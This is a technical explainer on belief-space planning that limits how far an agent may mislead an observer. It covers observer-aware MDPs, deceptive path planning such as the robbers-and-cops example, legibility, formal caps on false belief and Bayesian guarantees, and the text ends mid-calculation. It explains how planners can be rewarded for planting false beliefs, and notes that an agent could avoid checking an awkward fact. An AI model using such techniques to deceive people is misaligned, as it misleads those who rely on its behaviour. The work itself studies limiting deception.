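# Limits on an observer's false beliefs in belief-space planning

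## What does it mean to limit what an observer comes to believe?

Automated planning is the part of computer science that deals with programs that choose a course of action before carrying it out. Most planners consider only the physical consequences of an action, such as whether a parcel arrives and how much fuel the trip uses. Belief-space planning also considers how an action changes what somebody believes, represented as a probability distribution. That somebody may be an observer, meaning a person or machine watching the agent. A designer can then limit the observer's false beliefs by letting the agent pursue its goal as it likes, as long as the observer does not become too confident of something false.

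A limit on false beliefs may be needed even when no one intends to deceive. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, describe an autonomous car that keeps up its speed as it approaches a crosswalk and brakes late to save time. The car has detected the pedestrian and will stop, but for a few seconds the pedestrian has good reason to suspect otherwise. The false belief is a by-product of an efficient plan, and a planner that considers only travel time cannot account for it.

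### Decisions, beliefs and whose beliefs they are

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. One standard method, value iteration, gives every state a provisional value, then repeatedly updates it. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the expected discounted value of the next state, and the largest total becomes the state's new value.

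In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The agent receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state, and from these it maintains a belief: a probability for each state it might be in. Bayes' rule fixes how the belief changes. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

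where P(h) is the prior, P(e | h) is the likelihood of the evidence if h is true, and the result is the posterior. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a door is locked or open, and its sensor reads "locked" 90% of the time when the door is locked and 20% of the time when it is open. After one "locked" reading the robot's belief in a locked door is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. The robot can then plan over such beliefs as though they were ordinary states.

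That belief is the agent's own, whereas a limit on false belief applies to the belief the agent attributes to the observer. The two can differ completely. A robot may know where it is going while a person watching it has to guess. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, say the planner needs a second-order theory of mind, meaning that the robot has to estimate what the observer thinks the robot's goal is. They add that the observer may reason with an inaccurate model of the robot, and that the planner has to reproduce that inaccurate model. If the planner instead assumes the observer knows the robot's true costs and abilities, it will compute the wrong belief.

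### Observer-aware planning

The observer-aware MDP, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021, includes the observer's belief in the planning problem. It keeps the states, actions and transitions of an MDP and adds a set Θ of types and a function B. The types represent what the observer is unsure of about the agent, such as its goal, intentions or capabilities. B takes a history of states and actions and returns a probability distribution over Θ, which is what the agent assumes the observer would believe after watching that history. The reward may depend on the state, the action and this assumed belief.

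B could in principle be any function at all. Miura and Zilberstein mostly study the case where the observer follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid h_{t+1}) \propto \hat{P}(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid \theta, s_t)\, P(\theta \mid h_t)$$

The hat marks the likelihood as the observer's idea of how an agent of type θ would behave, which need not match how any agent does behave. The observer's prior and these hatted likelihoods together make up the *observer model*. The belief the observer ends up with is the *induced posterior*, written q.

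The likelihoods usually come from assuming that the observer expects roughly sensible behaviour. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(βQ\*), where Q\* is the best total reward obtainable after taking that action, given the agent's type, and β measures how rational the observer takes the agent to be. Miura and Zilberstein took this rule from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who found in 2009 that people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlate well with the results of Bayesian inference. Much of the research on deceptive path planning uses similar rules. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), for instance, the observer expects an approximately optimal path to each candidate goal and compares the actual trajectory with that expectation.

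How much a limit on false beliefs restricts an agent depends heavily on the observer model, including its rationality setting. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) proves that as the observer expects less and less efficiency from the agent, the predicted probabilities of all goals become equal whatever the agent does. No agent can mislead such an observer by choosing a different route, so a limit on her false beliefs would never restrict the agent.

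*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to an observer who sees the agent only in certain places. In one of the paper's mazes, the observer's belief in the middle goal falls because the agent has not appeared in a cell where she would have expected to see it. An agent can therefore change the observer's beliefs while out of sight, so a planner that respects a limit on those beliefs has to account for what she infers from not seeing the agent as well as from its actions.

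### Three routes

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no published study.

A delivery robot stands at a junction. Its true goal is A, and the only other plausible goal is B. Three routes lead to A: a short one (S, cost 4), a middle one (M, cost 5.5) and a long one (L, cost 7). An observer initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5, then sees which first leg the robot takes. S starts towards B and later cuts across to A through a passage she doesn't know about. She therefore expects a robot bound for A to take L most of the time, and a robot bound for B to start along S.

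| Route | Cost to reach A | Observer's probability of the first leg if the goal is A | Observer's probability of the first leg if the goal is B | Posterior on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 4/30 | 16/30 | 0.8 |
| M | 5.5 | 6/30 | 9/30 | 0.6 |
| L | 7 | 20/30 | 5/30 | 0.2 |

The priors are equal and cancel, so each posterior is the B likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods. For S that is 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, for M it is 9 / (9 + 6) = 0.6, and for L it is 5 / (5 + 20) = 0.2. The robot is not going to B on any of these routes, and the observer most strongly believes that it is on S, the lowest-cost route.

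The likelihoods also give the size of the observer's mistake. Under the exp(βQ\*) rule with β = 1, likelihoods of 20/30 and 4/30 mean that she thinks L is better than S by ln 5, about 1.6 units of cost, for a robot heading to A. L is actually 3 units worse. Persiani and Hellström had in mind this kind of gap between the observer's picture and the planner's.

### The same machinery for misleading, informing and holding back

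Much of the early work on planning around an observer was meant to deceive that observer. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, give the cleanest formulation. They use a belief-induced reward L(s, B, a, t), which depends on the agent's state s, the adversary's current belief B, the action a and the time t. In their running example, robbers head for one of several banks while the cops try to work out which. On a small grid, the robbers receive 10 if they reach the right bank while the cops believe they are heading for another, and −10 if the cops have guessed correctly. The cops' belief is a single bank. After each move by the robbers, the cops keep their current guess with probability 1 − p, and otherwise they pick uniformly among the banks that the move brought closer.

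Ornik and Topcu then combine the agent's position and the adversary's belief into a single *product state*. If the next belief depends only on the present position, belief and action, the problem is again an ordinary MDP, and the usual methods apply. When the agent does not know what the adversary currently believes, it has to keep a probability distribution over the adversary's possible beliefs, and the problem becomes related to a POMDP. The model then includes both the adversary's belief and the agent's uncertainty about it.

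This construction can also model behaviour other than deceit. Miura and Zilberstein produce several kinds of behaviour from one model by changing the reward. An agent rewarded for the observer's belief in a false goal will mislead her. An agent rewarded for the entropy of her belief, a measure of how undecided she is, will try to keep its goal unclear. An agent penalized for the distance between her belief and the truth becomes *legible*, meaning that its behaviour makes its purpose plain. They illustrate legibility with a robot stacking lettered blocks to spell ARMS when the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The efficient first move, lifting the S out of the way, suits both words. The legible robot first puts the R on the A, which makes RAMS harder to build and so reveals that the goal is ARMS.

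Later work uses the framework for both deception and legibility. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) still starts from a belief-induced reward, but places it in a "deceptive MDP" that contains the true reward function and at least one decoy. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents a motion planner that can make a single trajectory legible to one observer and uninformative to another, mainly by passing through the region the first can see and staying out of the region the second can see.

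Of the three routes, a robot that aims to make the observer believe in B takes S. A robot that minimizes only cost also takes S, so nobody could tell the deceptive robot from the cost-minimizing one by its route. The legible robot takes L, which adds 3 units of cost but lowers the false belief to 0.2. A robot that aims to stay unreadable takes M, where the observer's entropy is 0.97 bits, compared with 0.72 bits on either of the other routes.

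A robot that only has to avoid misleading an observer has a more modest aim than any of these. It must keep her false beliefs below some level but can leave her in doubt, whereas a legible robot must convey the truth as strongly as possible.

### The problem in general form

Write F for the set of false propositions that the designer cares about, c for the highest acceptable probability, and q_t(f) for the induced posterior of proposition f at time t. The planner must then find a policy π that solves

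$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_t(f) \le c \;\text{ for every } f \in F$$

The reward is the ordinary task reward. Belief enters only through the constraint, whereas in the models above it enters through the reward. (A bound on the probability itself is only one way to write the limit, and one can also ask for it to hold on average or after every possible history.)

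In the three-route example with c = 0.7, the robot may not take route S because it would leave the observer's belief at 0.8. Routes M and L are still allowed. M leaves her belief at 0.6 and has the lower cost, so the robot takes M, and the limit adds 1.5 units to its cost. The limit has no effect if c is 0.8 or higher, and it rules out every route if c is below 0.2.

Ornik and Topcu come close to this formulation. They allow extra constraints on the agent's policy, such as a rule that the agent must never go near a false goal, and they observe that such a rule may make deception much less effective. But this rule restricts where the agent can go, so it affects beliefs only indirectly. In a space of product states, one could restrict beliefs directly by removing every state whose belief component exceeds c. Their framework allows this, but they do not do it.

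An agent can also satisfy the constraint by sending messages, which Miura and Zilberstein (2024) add to the available actions in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*. In their experiments, the observer assumes that an agent sends a correct message with probability 0.4, an incorrect one with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the delivery robot has a message meaning "I am going to A". After the first leg of S, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of B, and the message favours A by 4 to 1, so the observer ends up believing B with probability 0.5. S, the lowest-cost route, becomes acceptable again, and is worth taking if the message costs less than 1.5. The limit on belief therefore rules out S only when the robot takes it without sending the message. From here on, the robot has no such message.

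An agent knows whether an observer's belief about the agent's own goal is false, but it may be unsure whether her belief about the world is. For example, a robot that assigns a probability of 0.82 to a door being locked cannot treat the observer's belief that the door is open as simply false. Any limit the robot follows therefore has to refer to its own belief as well as hers.

### What the observer knows about the agent

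The posteriors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 hold for a *fixed-model observer*, whose assumptions about the agent stay the same when the agent changes its policy. Most of the planning literature uses this kind of observer, partly because it is convenient. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, for example, the observer's prediction depends only on where the agent started and where it is now, so the planner can compute every prediction in advance. A *policy-aware observer* knows the policy the agent actually follows and applies Bayes' rule to that policy. Miura and Zilberstein explain the difference with two possible goals, X and Y. An agent bound for X can move towards Y to plant a false belief, but an observer who is aware of the manipulation may take the move as a sign of X. Lepers and colleagues make a similar point about agents that hide their goals, noting that the standard model assumes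 an unsuspecting observer and that dropping this assumption would typically require game theory. The delivery robot's figure of 0.6 on route M is therefore reliable only while the observer has not learned that the robot chooses M to stay under 0.7.

### Where answers can come from

Little work appears to address this question directly. The nearest is *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018), which treats what an observer may infer as a constraint on the plan. Zhang, Shell and O'Kane knew of no earlier planning work that did this for required and forbidden information together. The designer writes a logical formula about the set of world states that the observer still considers possible, and the formula must hold after every possible sequence of events. In their example, a robot inspects a nuclear site and must keep an outside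 observer from learning which of two reactor types is there. The robot cannot protect the secret by not learning it, because the measurement depends on the reactor type.

Zhang and colleagues represent what the observer believes with sets, which have no degrees of belief, so they can't express a cap of 0.7. All the likelihoods on the three routes are positive, so the observer never rules out either goal, and a requirement that A remain possible would let the robot take S. Their treatment of the observer's knowledge still applies here. It ranges from an observer who knows the exact plan to one who knows nothing of it. If she knows the exact plan, whether a plan is permissible depends on what she would infer from it, so a search can no longer check candidates against a fixed list of her reactions.

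Anyone working on the probabilistic problem has to borrow from other fields. Observer-aware planning provides the model of the observer and the product state, though solving its problems exactly is intractable in the worst case. Research on constrained MDPs and POMDPs, where a planner maximises reward while keeping some other quantity within a limit, provides algorithms. Economists who study persuasion have worked on senders who are barred from inducing certain posteriors, and privacy researchers have worked on bounding how far a disclosure can move an onlooker's belief. Studies of deception in people and in language models bear on whether a modelled observer resembles a real one. All these fields address other problems, so anyone using their results to limit false belief first has to check that the assumptions still hold.

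## How can a limit on false belief be written as a formula?

The constraint q_t(f) ≤ c limits the probability that the observer assigns to one proposition, f, at every moment of the plan, regardless of what the observer believed beforehand. It does not specify how the limit applies when a plan's uncertain outcomes could lead the observer to different beliefs. A designer can choose differently on each of these points, and a plan that satisfies one version of the constraint may violate another.

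### What to measure

The simplest quantity to limit is the probability that the observer gives to a false proposition named by the designer. This suits cases where one error is dangerous, such as a pedestrian's belief that a car will stop when it won't. But the observer's error can be divided among several false propositions, each under its own cap. Suppose the delivery robot is going to A and has a third possible goal, C, and the observer gives A a probability of 0.2 and B and C 0.4 each. Both false goals are well below a cap of 0.7, but she thinks it 80% likely that the robot is not going to A.

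To count all the errors together, write θ\* for the true hypothesis and limit the total false mass:

$$\sum_{\theta \neq \theta^*} q_t(\theta) = 1 - q_t(\theta^*) \le c$$

Wu and Lin (2018), in *Privacy Preserving Controller Synthesis via Belief Abstraction*, use a sum of this kind to hide from a company's suppliers when its stock is very low or very high, since they could use the information to adjust their prices. The probabilities a supplier gives to these two extremes may never add up to more than 0.8. With separate caps of 0.6, a supplier could give each extreme 0.5 and be certain that the stock was not at its ordinary level. Wu and Lin's sum always covers the same secret states. To limit false belief, it would have to cover every hypothesis except the true one, so its terms would depend on which hypothesis is true.

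Another way to measure error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \ln \frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to what is likely under P. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. The order of P and Q matters because Q is judged against P.

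If the agent knows the truth, P puts probability 1 on θ\* and only one term of the sum remains, so D(truth‖q) = −ln q(θ\*). *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) derives the same expression for a speaker who chooses words by their effect on a listener's beliefs, but with the sign reversed so that better utterances score higher. A cap of 0.7 on total false mass leaves at least 0.3 for the truth, and −ln 0.3 is 1.204, so the cap is equivalent to a bound of 1.204 nats on KL. On the three routes to A, the divergence is 1.609 for S, 0.916 for M and 0.223 for L, so the bound excludes S, as the cap did.

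Two plans with the same average false mass can have different average KL. For example, one plan might always leave the observer with a false mass of 0.099, while another leaves her at 0.99 one time in ten and at zero otherwise. Both have an average false mass of 0.099, but the average KL is 0.104 for the first and 0.461 for the second, because KL rises steeply as the probability of the truth approaches zero. KL is thus the better choice for a designer who worries most about rare, severe errors. Neither measure depends on which falsehood the observer believes.

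A different divergence, D(q‖p), compares the observer's posterior with her own prior p. *Privug* (2020), which deals with leaks of personal data through a program's output, interprets it as the information an attacker has gained. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints*, suggest a threshold on it to limit what an advertising platform reveals about a web user to advertisers. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) proposes it as a measure of how relevant a remark is to its audience. All three use it to measure how much someone's belief has changed, regardless of whether the change was towards the truth.

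For limiting false belief, that makes it a poor measure. Take an observer who starts at 0.5. Moving her to 0.99 on the truth costs

0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.637 nats,

and moving her to 0.8 on a falsehood costs

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats.

A bound of 0.2 blocks the first and permits the second. Of the three routes, S leads the observer to assign probability 0.8 to the false goal and L leads her to assign it 0.2, but both beliefs are 0.193 nats from her prior. Any bound on D(q‖p) that excludes S, the most misleading route, therefore also excludes L, the most informative one.

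### Where the observer started

A prior can still serve in a limit on false belief if the formula keeps track of direction. The caps above are *level caps*, which apply to the observer's probability whatever it was before. A *movement cap* limits how far that probability may rise:

$$q_t(f) - p(f) \le m$$

The table compares a level cap of 0.7 with a movement cap of 0.1 on the three routes when the observer's prior changes but her likelihoods stay the same.

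| Prior on B | Posterior after S | Posterior after M | Posterior after L | Level cap permits | Movement cap permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.01 | S, M, L | M, L |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | M, L | M, L |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.69 | L | S, M, L |

An observer who starts with a belief of 0.9 in B is badly wrong before the robot moves. The level cap requires the robot to correct her, at a cost of 3 units, even though it didn't cause her error. The movement cap allows it to leave her belief unchanged. If she starts at 0.05 instead, the level cap has no effect, and the robot may more than triple her belief in B.

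The choice between a movement cap and a level cap depends partly on what the designer thinks an agent owes an observer, which philosophers also disagree about. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the traditional definition of deception, causing someone to believe something false, with accounts that can also count letting someone continue to believe it. A movement cap fits the traditional definition, while a level cap covers both.

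In the bottom row of the table, the movement cap permits S only because the observer already gives B a probability of 0.9, which has little room left to rise. Measuring movement in log-odds removes this oddity. The odds on B are its probability divided by the probability of A, and under Bayes' rule the first leg of S multiplies them by 4 from any starting point. A cap that lets the odds at most double therefore excludes S in every row. To apply this cap, the planner needs the observer's likelihoods but not her prior.

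Abdulhai and colleagues apply a movement measure to conversations between language models, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. To compute "belief misalignment", they subtract the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts before the conversation from the distance after it, then divide the result by the number of things the speaker said. They compare this with an older measure, "deceptive regret", which adds up the sizes of the listener's belief changes regardless of direction. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated at 0.788 with misalignment and at 0.738 with regret. One would expect misalignment to correlate more strongly, but with 60 dialogues a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. Regret may do well here because a persuasive seller's large effects on a buyer's beliefs are mostly harmful. That pattern might not hold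 for a planner that optimizes against the measure.

A cap on how far the observer's belief can move should measure the change from her belief before the agent did anything. If the cap instead compares each belief with the previous one, an agent limited to a rise of 0.05 per step can still raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps.

### When the limit applies

An end-only limit applies only to the final belief, requiring q_T(f) ≤ c. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) has a requirement of this type, although its observer holds a set of possible states without probabilities. The agent's plan produces a sequence of these sets, and only the last must meet the condition. End-only limits suit a report or a lesson, where nobody acts on what the listener believes partway through. They are little help with the delivery robot. Route S meets the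 limit because an observer who watches the robot arrive at A no longer believes it is going to B. The car that brakes late at the crosswalk would also meet the limit, since the pedestrian can see by the end that it has stopped.

An every-step limit requires q_t(f) ≤ c for all t, as Wu and Lin's does. It protects an observer who might act at any moment, but a single brief lapse is enough to rule out a plan. A summed limit lies between the two:

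$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t(f) \le C$$

Suppose the observer's belief in a falsehood, summed over ten steps, may not exceed C = 2.5. A plan that keeps her belief at 0.8 for two steps and at 0.1 for the other eight has a total of 2.4 and passes. A plan that keeps it at 0.3 throughout has a total of 3 and fails, although she never comes close to believing the falsehood. A summed limit makes sense if the harm builds up over time, but it can allow a high peak. If the planner also discounts the sum as it discounts rewards, with γ = 0.9, a false belief at step 20 counts for about an eighth of what it would at the start.

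### What happens across possible outcomes

Suppose a door on the robot's way is shut one time in ten, and the detour takes it past B. The observer ends at 0.6 if the door is open and at 0.95 if it is shut. Whether the plan respects a cap of 0.7 depends on how the limit treats the two outcomes:

$$\text{average:}\;\; \mathbb{E}[q_T(f)] \le c \qquad \text{chance:}\;\; P\big(q_T(f) \le c\big) \ge 1-\epsilon \qquad \text{every case:}\;\; q_T(f) \le c \text{ in every possible outcome}$$

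The average is 0.635, so the plan meets the average limit. It meets the chance limit if ε is at least 0.1, and it breaks the every-case limit.

Babichenko and colleagues define the average and every-case versions for persuasion, where a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. They also show that an every-case limit is a special case of an average one. Requiring a function g of the posterior never to exceed c is the same as requiring the average of max(g, c) to be at most c. Because max(g, c) is never below c, its average can be at most c only if it equals c in every outcome, which means that g never exceeds c. A method that handles every continuous average limit therefore handles every-case limits too.

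Every-case limits are also common in privacy research. Xu and Zhao (2025, *Privacy-Constrained Signals*) represent several of them, including differential privacy, as a set of permitted posteriors within which every signal must keep the observer's belief. They assume that if a signal is permissible, so is any less informative one, and they call this natural for any reasonable notion of privacy. The assumption fails for limits on false belief. If the observer initially assigns a falsehood probability 0.8 and the cap is 0.7, silence breaks the limit, while the plain truth satisfies it. Under a movement cap, silence and the full truth are both acceptable, but a partial disclosure that happens to mislead is not. Results that depend on the assumption therefore do not carry over to either kind of cap.

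The choice of time and the choice of outcomes interact, and a notation from robotics keeps them apart. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, split a limit in two. An *inner constraint* examines one possible future and decides whether the sequence of beliefs in it is acceptable. An *outer constraint* sets the share of futures that must pass. The inner one has a threshold δ for a function φ of the belief, and the outer one has the tolerance ε. Their beliefs are the robot's own, about matters such as whether it will hit an obstacle. Putting the observer's posterior in their place, with φ as her probability of the truth, gives

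$$P\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{q_t(\theta^*) \ge \delta\} = 1\Big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The symbol **1**{·} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if the condition holds at every step. Here δ is the lowest probability the observer may assign to the truth, and ε is the largest share of futures in which her probability may ever fall below δ. With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, her probability of the truth must be at least 0.3 at every step in at least 95% of futures.

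Small changes to the formula give other limits. Zhitnikov and Indelman's cumulative form gives the summed limit by replacing the product with a test on a sum over time. Setting φ to zero at every step but the last gives the end-only limit, and setting ε to zero gives the every-case limit, at least over the futures that the planner examines. Because φ can be any function of the belief, the formula can also express a KL bound. If the observer sees things that the agent doesn't, the agent can only estimate her belief, and the outer probability must also account for that uncertainty.

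The constraint above applies ε to a whole history. Applying a probability to each step separately gives a different guarantee. If the cap held with probability 0.95 at each step and violations were independent, only 36% of 20-step histories would be free of violations.

Averaging also loses information. The usual chance constraint in robotics bounds the probability that the robot's path is safe, and Zhitnikov and Indelman object that this averages over the beliefs the robot might come to hold. The equivalent for an observer would bound her average false mass. A plan that always leaves her false mass at 0.1 has the same average as one that leaves her completely convinced of a falsehood one time in ten and with no false mass the rest of the time. If her false mass may exceed 0.5 with probability at most ε = 0.05, only the first plan passes.

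To set either threshold, the designer must know what level of belief is acceptable. In *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (2023), Zhitnikov and Indelman also consider leaving δ open. The planner then looks for the largest δ that a plan can meet with probability 1 − ε, which is called Value at Risk in finance. For an observer, the planner would rank plans by the level of belief in the truth that the observer would reach or exceed in, say, 95% of futures.

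### When the agent is unsure of the truth

The formulas so far contain θ\*, which an agent often doesn't know. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.9 to a door being locked, and the observer gives it 0.95 after hearing from the robot. One time in ten, the door is unlocked and she is badly wrong.

An every-case limit measured against the truth must hold whether the door is open or locked. With a cap of 0.7, the observer's probability for "locked" must be at most 0.7 in case the door is open and at least 0.3 in case it is locked. Unless the robot is certain, it must keep her probability in that range, however good its evidence is. A robot 99.9% sure that the door is locked could not convince her of it, so in practice it would have to stay silent. If her probability were already 0.8, the robot would even have to lower it, although it also believes the door is locked.

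*Active Privacy-utility Trade-off Against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary* (Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz, 2021) describes a privacy system that is deliberately designed to fall silent in the same way. A user shares sensor data that reveals something useful along with something secret, and nobody knows the true value of either. The limit therefore applies to the adversary's belief in every possible value of the secret, and the user stops sharing once any of these beliefs reaches the threshold. In simulations with three possible secrets, the policy that aimed to reveal the useful fact stopped after about 105 steps at a threshold of 0.65 and after about 780 at 0.95. Choosing sensors at random led to a stop within ten steps or so. Choosing them carefully can delay the stop for a long time, but a rule that stops sharing whenever the observer becomes confident of anything is wrong for an agent whose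 purpose is to inform.

Relaxing the every-case requirement only partly helps. A chance limit with ε = 0.1 lets the robot speak, because the door is locked with probability 0.9, but it also lets the robot make the observer completely certain. An average limit on false mass is worse, since it rewards exaggeration. If the observer ends up 0.9 sure that the door is locked, like the robot, her expected false mass is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This falls to 0.14 if she is 0.95 sure and to 0.10 if she is certain, so the robot does best by this measure when it makes her certain of something it doubts.

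The alternative is to take the agent's own belief as the standard. Write a for that belief and limit D(a‖q). Scontras and colleagues use this divergence for a speaker who is not sure of the facts, and its connection with the truth is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim a}\big[-\ln q(\theta)\big] = H(a) + D(a \,\|\, q)$$

The left side is the agent's estimate of the observer's expected KL error. H(a) is the entropy of the agent's own belief, 0.325 nats in the door example, and nothing the agent says can reduce it. The remaining term is the error due to the difference between the observer's belief and the agent's. It is zero if the observer ends at 0.9, 0.021 if she ends at 0.95 and 0.144 if she ends at 0.99. A bound of 0.05 on this term would permit the overstatement at 0.95 but not the one at 0.99.

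The same bound would also rule out silence towards an observer who starts at 0.5, since her divergence from the robot's belief is 0.368. This level cap therefore obliges the agent to share what it knows. A designer who only wants the agent not to mislead can use a movement version, D(a‖q) ≤ D(a‖p), which silence always satisfies. It requires the observer's final belief q to be no further from the agent's belief a than her initial belief p was.

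D(a‖q) becomes infinite when the observer gives zero probability to something the agent thinks possible. In an example from *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020), a speaker believes that between 40 and 100 people came to a party, most probably 70, and puts 80% of her probability between 60 and 80. If she says "between 60 and 80" and 85 people came, she has ruled out the right answer. A listener who takes her literally gives every number outside the range a probability of zero, but the speaker gives those numbers a total probability of 0.2, so the divergence is infinite and no finite bound allows the remark. "Around 70" rules nothing out and still conveys which numbers are likely. Scontras and colleagues note that, as a general consequence, a speaker in their basic model never chooses an utterance that might be false as far as she knows.

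An infinite value is partly justified when the observer gives zero probability to a state the agent considers possible, since Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero and the observer could not recover from the error. But it also means that a tiny change in a probability can make the total jump from finite to infinite. If the agent gives a state one chance in a million and the observer gives it one in a billion, the state adds about seven millionths of a nat. If a program rounds the observer's probability down to zero, the total is infinite. A planner that uses this measure therefore needs an observer model that keeps every probability above zero.

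A more serious weakness is that the limit measures the observer's beliefs against the agent's, which may themselves be false. If the agent is 99% sure of a falsehood and makes the observer 99% sure of it too, the divergence between their beliefs is zero. The limit also gives the agent no reason to learn more, and an agent that would rather not reveal an awkward fact could avoid checking it.

The table lists each form, what it permits and what it misses. The rows that mention θ\* or a false f require the agent to know the truth. The last row uses the agent's belief as the standard instead.

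| Form | Formula | What it permits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named proposition | q(f) ≤ c | Doubt, and belief in falsehoods nobody listed | Errors spread over several falsehoods |
| Total false mass | 1 − q(θ\*) ≤ c | Any division of belief among the falsehoods | Which falsehood the observer believes |
| KL from the truth | −ln q(θ\*) ≤ κ | The same beliefs as a cap on total false mass | Which falsehood she believes |
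| KL from the prior | D(q‖p) ≤ κ | Small changes in either direction | Whether a change is towards the truth |
| Movement cap | q(f) − p(f) ≤ m | Leaving existing errors alone | Errors the observer began with |
| End-only | q_T(f) ≤ c | Misleading her for a time | What she does before the end |
| Every step | q_t(f) ≤ c for all t | Lasting doubt below the cap | How long a moderate error lasts |
| Summed | Σ q_t(f) ≤ C | Short periods of strong false belief | The height of the peak |
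| Average | E[q(f)] ≤ c | Rare, severe errors offset by accurate beliefs elsewhere | How errors vary between outcomes |
| Chance | P(q(f) ≤ c) ≥ 1 − ε | Any error at all in a share ε of outcomes | How bad the worst outcomes are |
| Every case | q(f) ≤ c in every outcome | Only plans with no outcome above the cap | How unlikely a violation is |
| KL from the agent's belief | D(a‖q) ≤ κ | Passing on uncertain beliefs at about their true strength | The agent's own mistakes |

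## What does a limit do when the observer knows how the agent chooses?

An observer with fixed ideas about how robots behave has posteriors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three routes. Suppose instead that she knows every robot bound for A takes S, while robots bound for B still choose their first leg with the probabilities in the table. The first leg of S then has probability 1 if the goal is A and 16/30 if it is B, so her posterior on B is 16/46, or 0.35. If she knew that every robot bound for A took M instead, her posterior on B after the first leg of M would be 9/39, or 0.23. A cap of 0.7 on her false belief would allow both policies.

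An observer who knows how the agent chooses is harder to mislead because she treats the agent's habits as evidence. A designer should therefore work out how well this already protects her before adding a limit.

### What Bayes' rule guarantees without a limit

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who has a die that may be loaded. She gives probability 0.9 to a fair die and 0.1 to a loaded one that shows five spots 1/5 of the time and each other face 4/25 of the time. Suppose the die is loaded and she throws it once. If she sees a five, her belief that it is loaded rises from 0.1 to 2/17, about 0.118. But 80% of the time she sees another face, and her belief falls to 8/83, about 0.096. A single throw therefore usually moves her away from the truth, but the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often a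 loaded die produces them, is 0.10064, slightly above her prior.

The same holds for any signal. Let p be the observer's prior on the true hypothesis θ\*, ρ_j the probability of signal j if θ\* is true, and λ_j the overall probability she gives to signal j before she sees it. Her posterior on the truth after signal j is pρ_j/λ_j, so its average when θ\* is true is

$$\mathbb{E}[q(\theta^*) \mid \theta^*] = \sum_j \rho_j \cdot \frac{p\,\rho_j}{\lambda_j} = p \sum_j \frac{\rho_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

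It remains to show that the last sum is at least 1. Francetich and Kreps do this with the concavity of the logarithm, but expanding a square is quicker:

$$\sum_j \frac{(\rho_j-\lambda_j)^2}{\lambda_j} = \sum_j \frac{\rho_j^2}{\lambda_j} - 2\sum_j \rho_j + \sum_j \lambda_j = \sum_j \frac{\rho_j^2}{\lambda_j} - 1$$

The left side cannot be negative, so the average posterior on the truth is never below the prior. It equals the prior only if ρ_j = λ_j for every signal, in which case she learns nothing from the signals about whether θ\* is true.

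Francetich and Kreps asked many economists and statisticians whether they knew this result, and none did. They trace a stronger version to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who credited it to Turing. In this version, the average of ln q(θ\*) is at least ln p, so the observer's KL divergence from the truth cannot rise on average either.

For the three routes, suppose that robots bound for A really do take S, M and L with probabilities 4/30, 6/30 and 20/30, as the observer expects. Her average posterior on A is then

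(4/30)(0.2) + (6/30)(0.4) + (20/30)(0.8) = 0.64,

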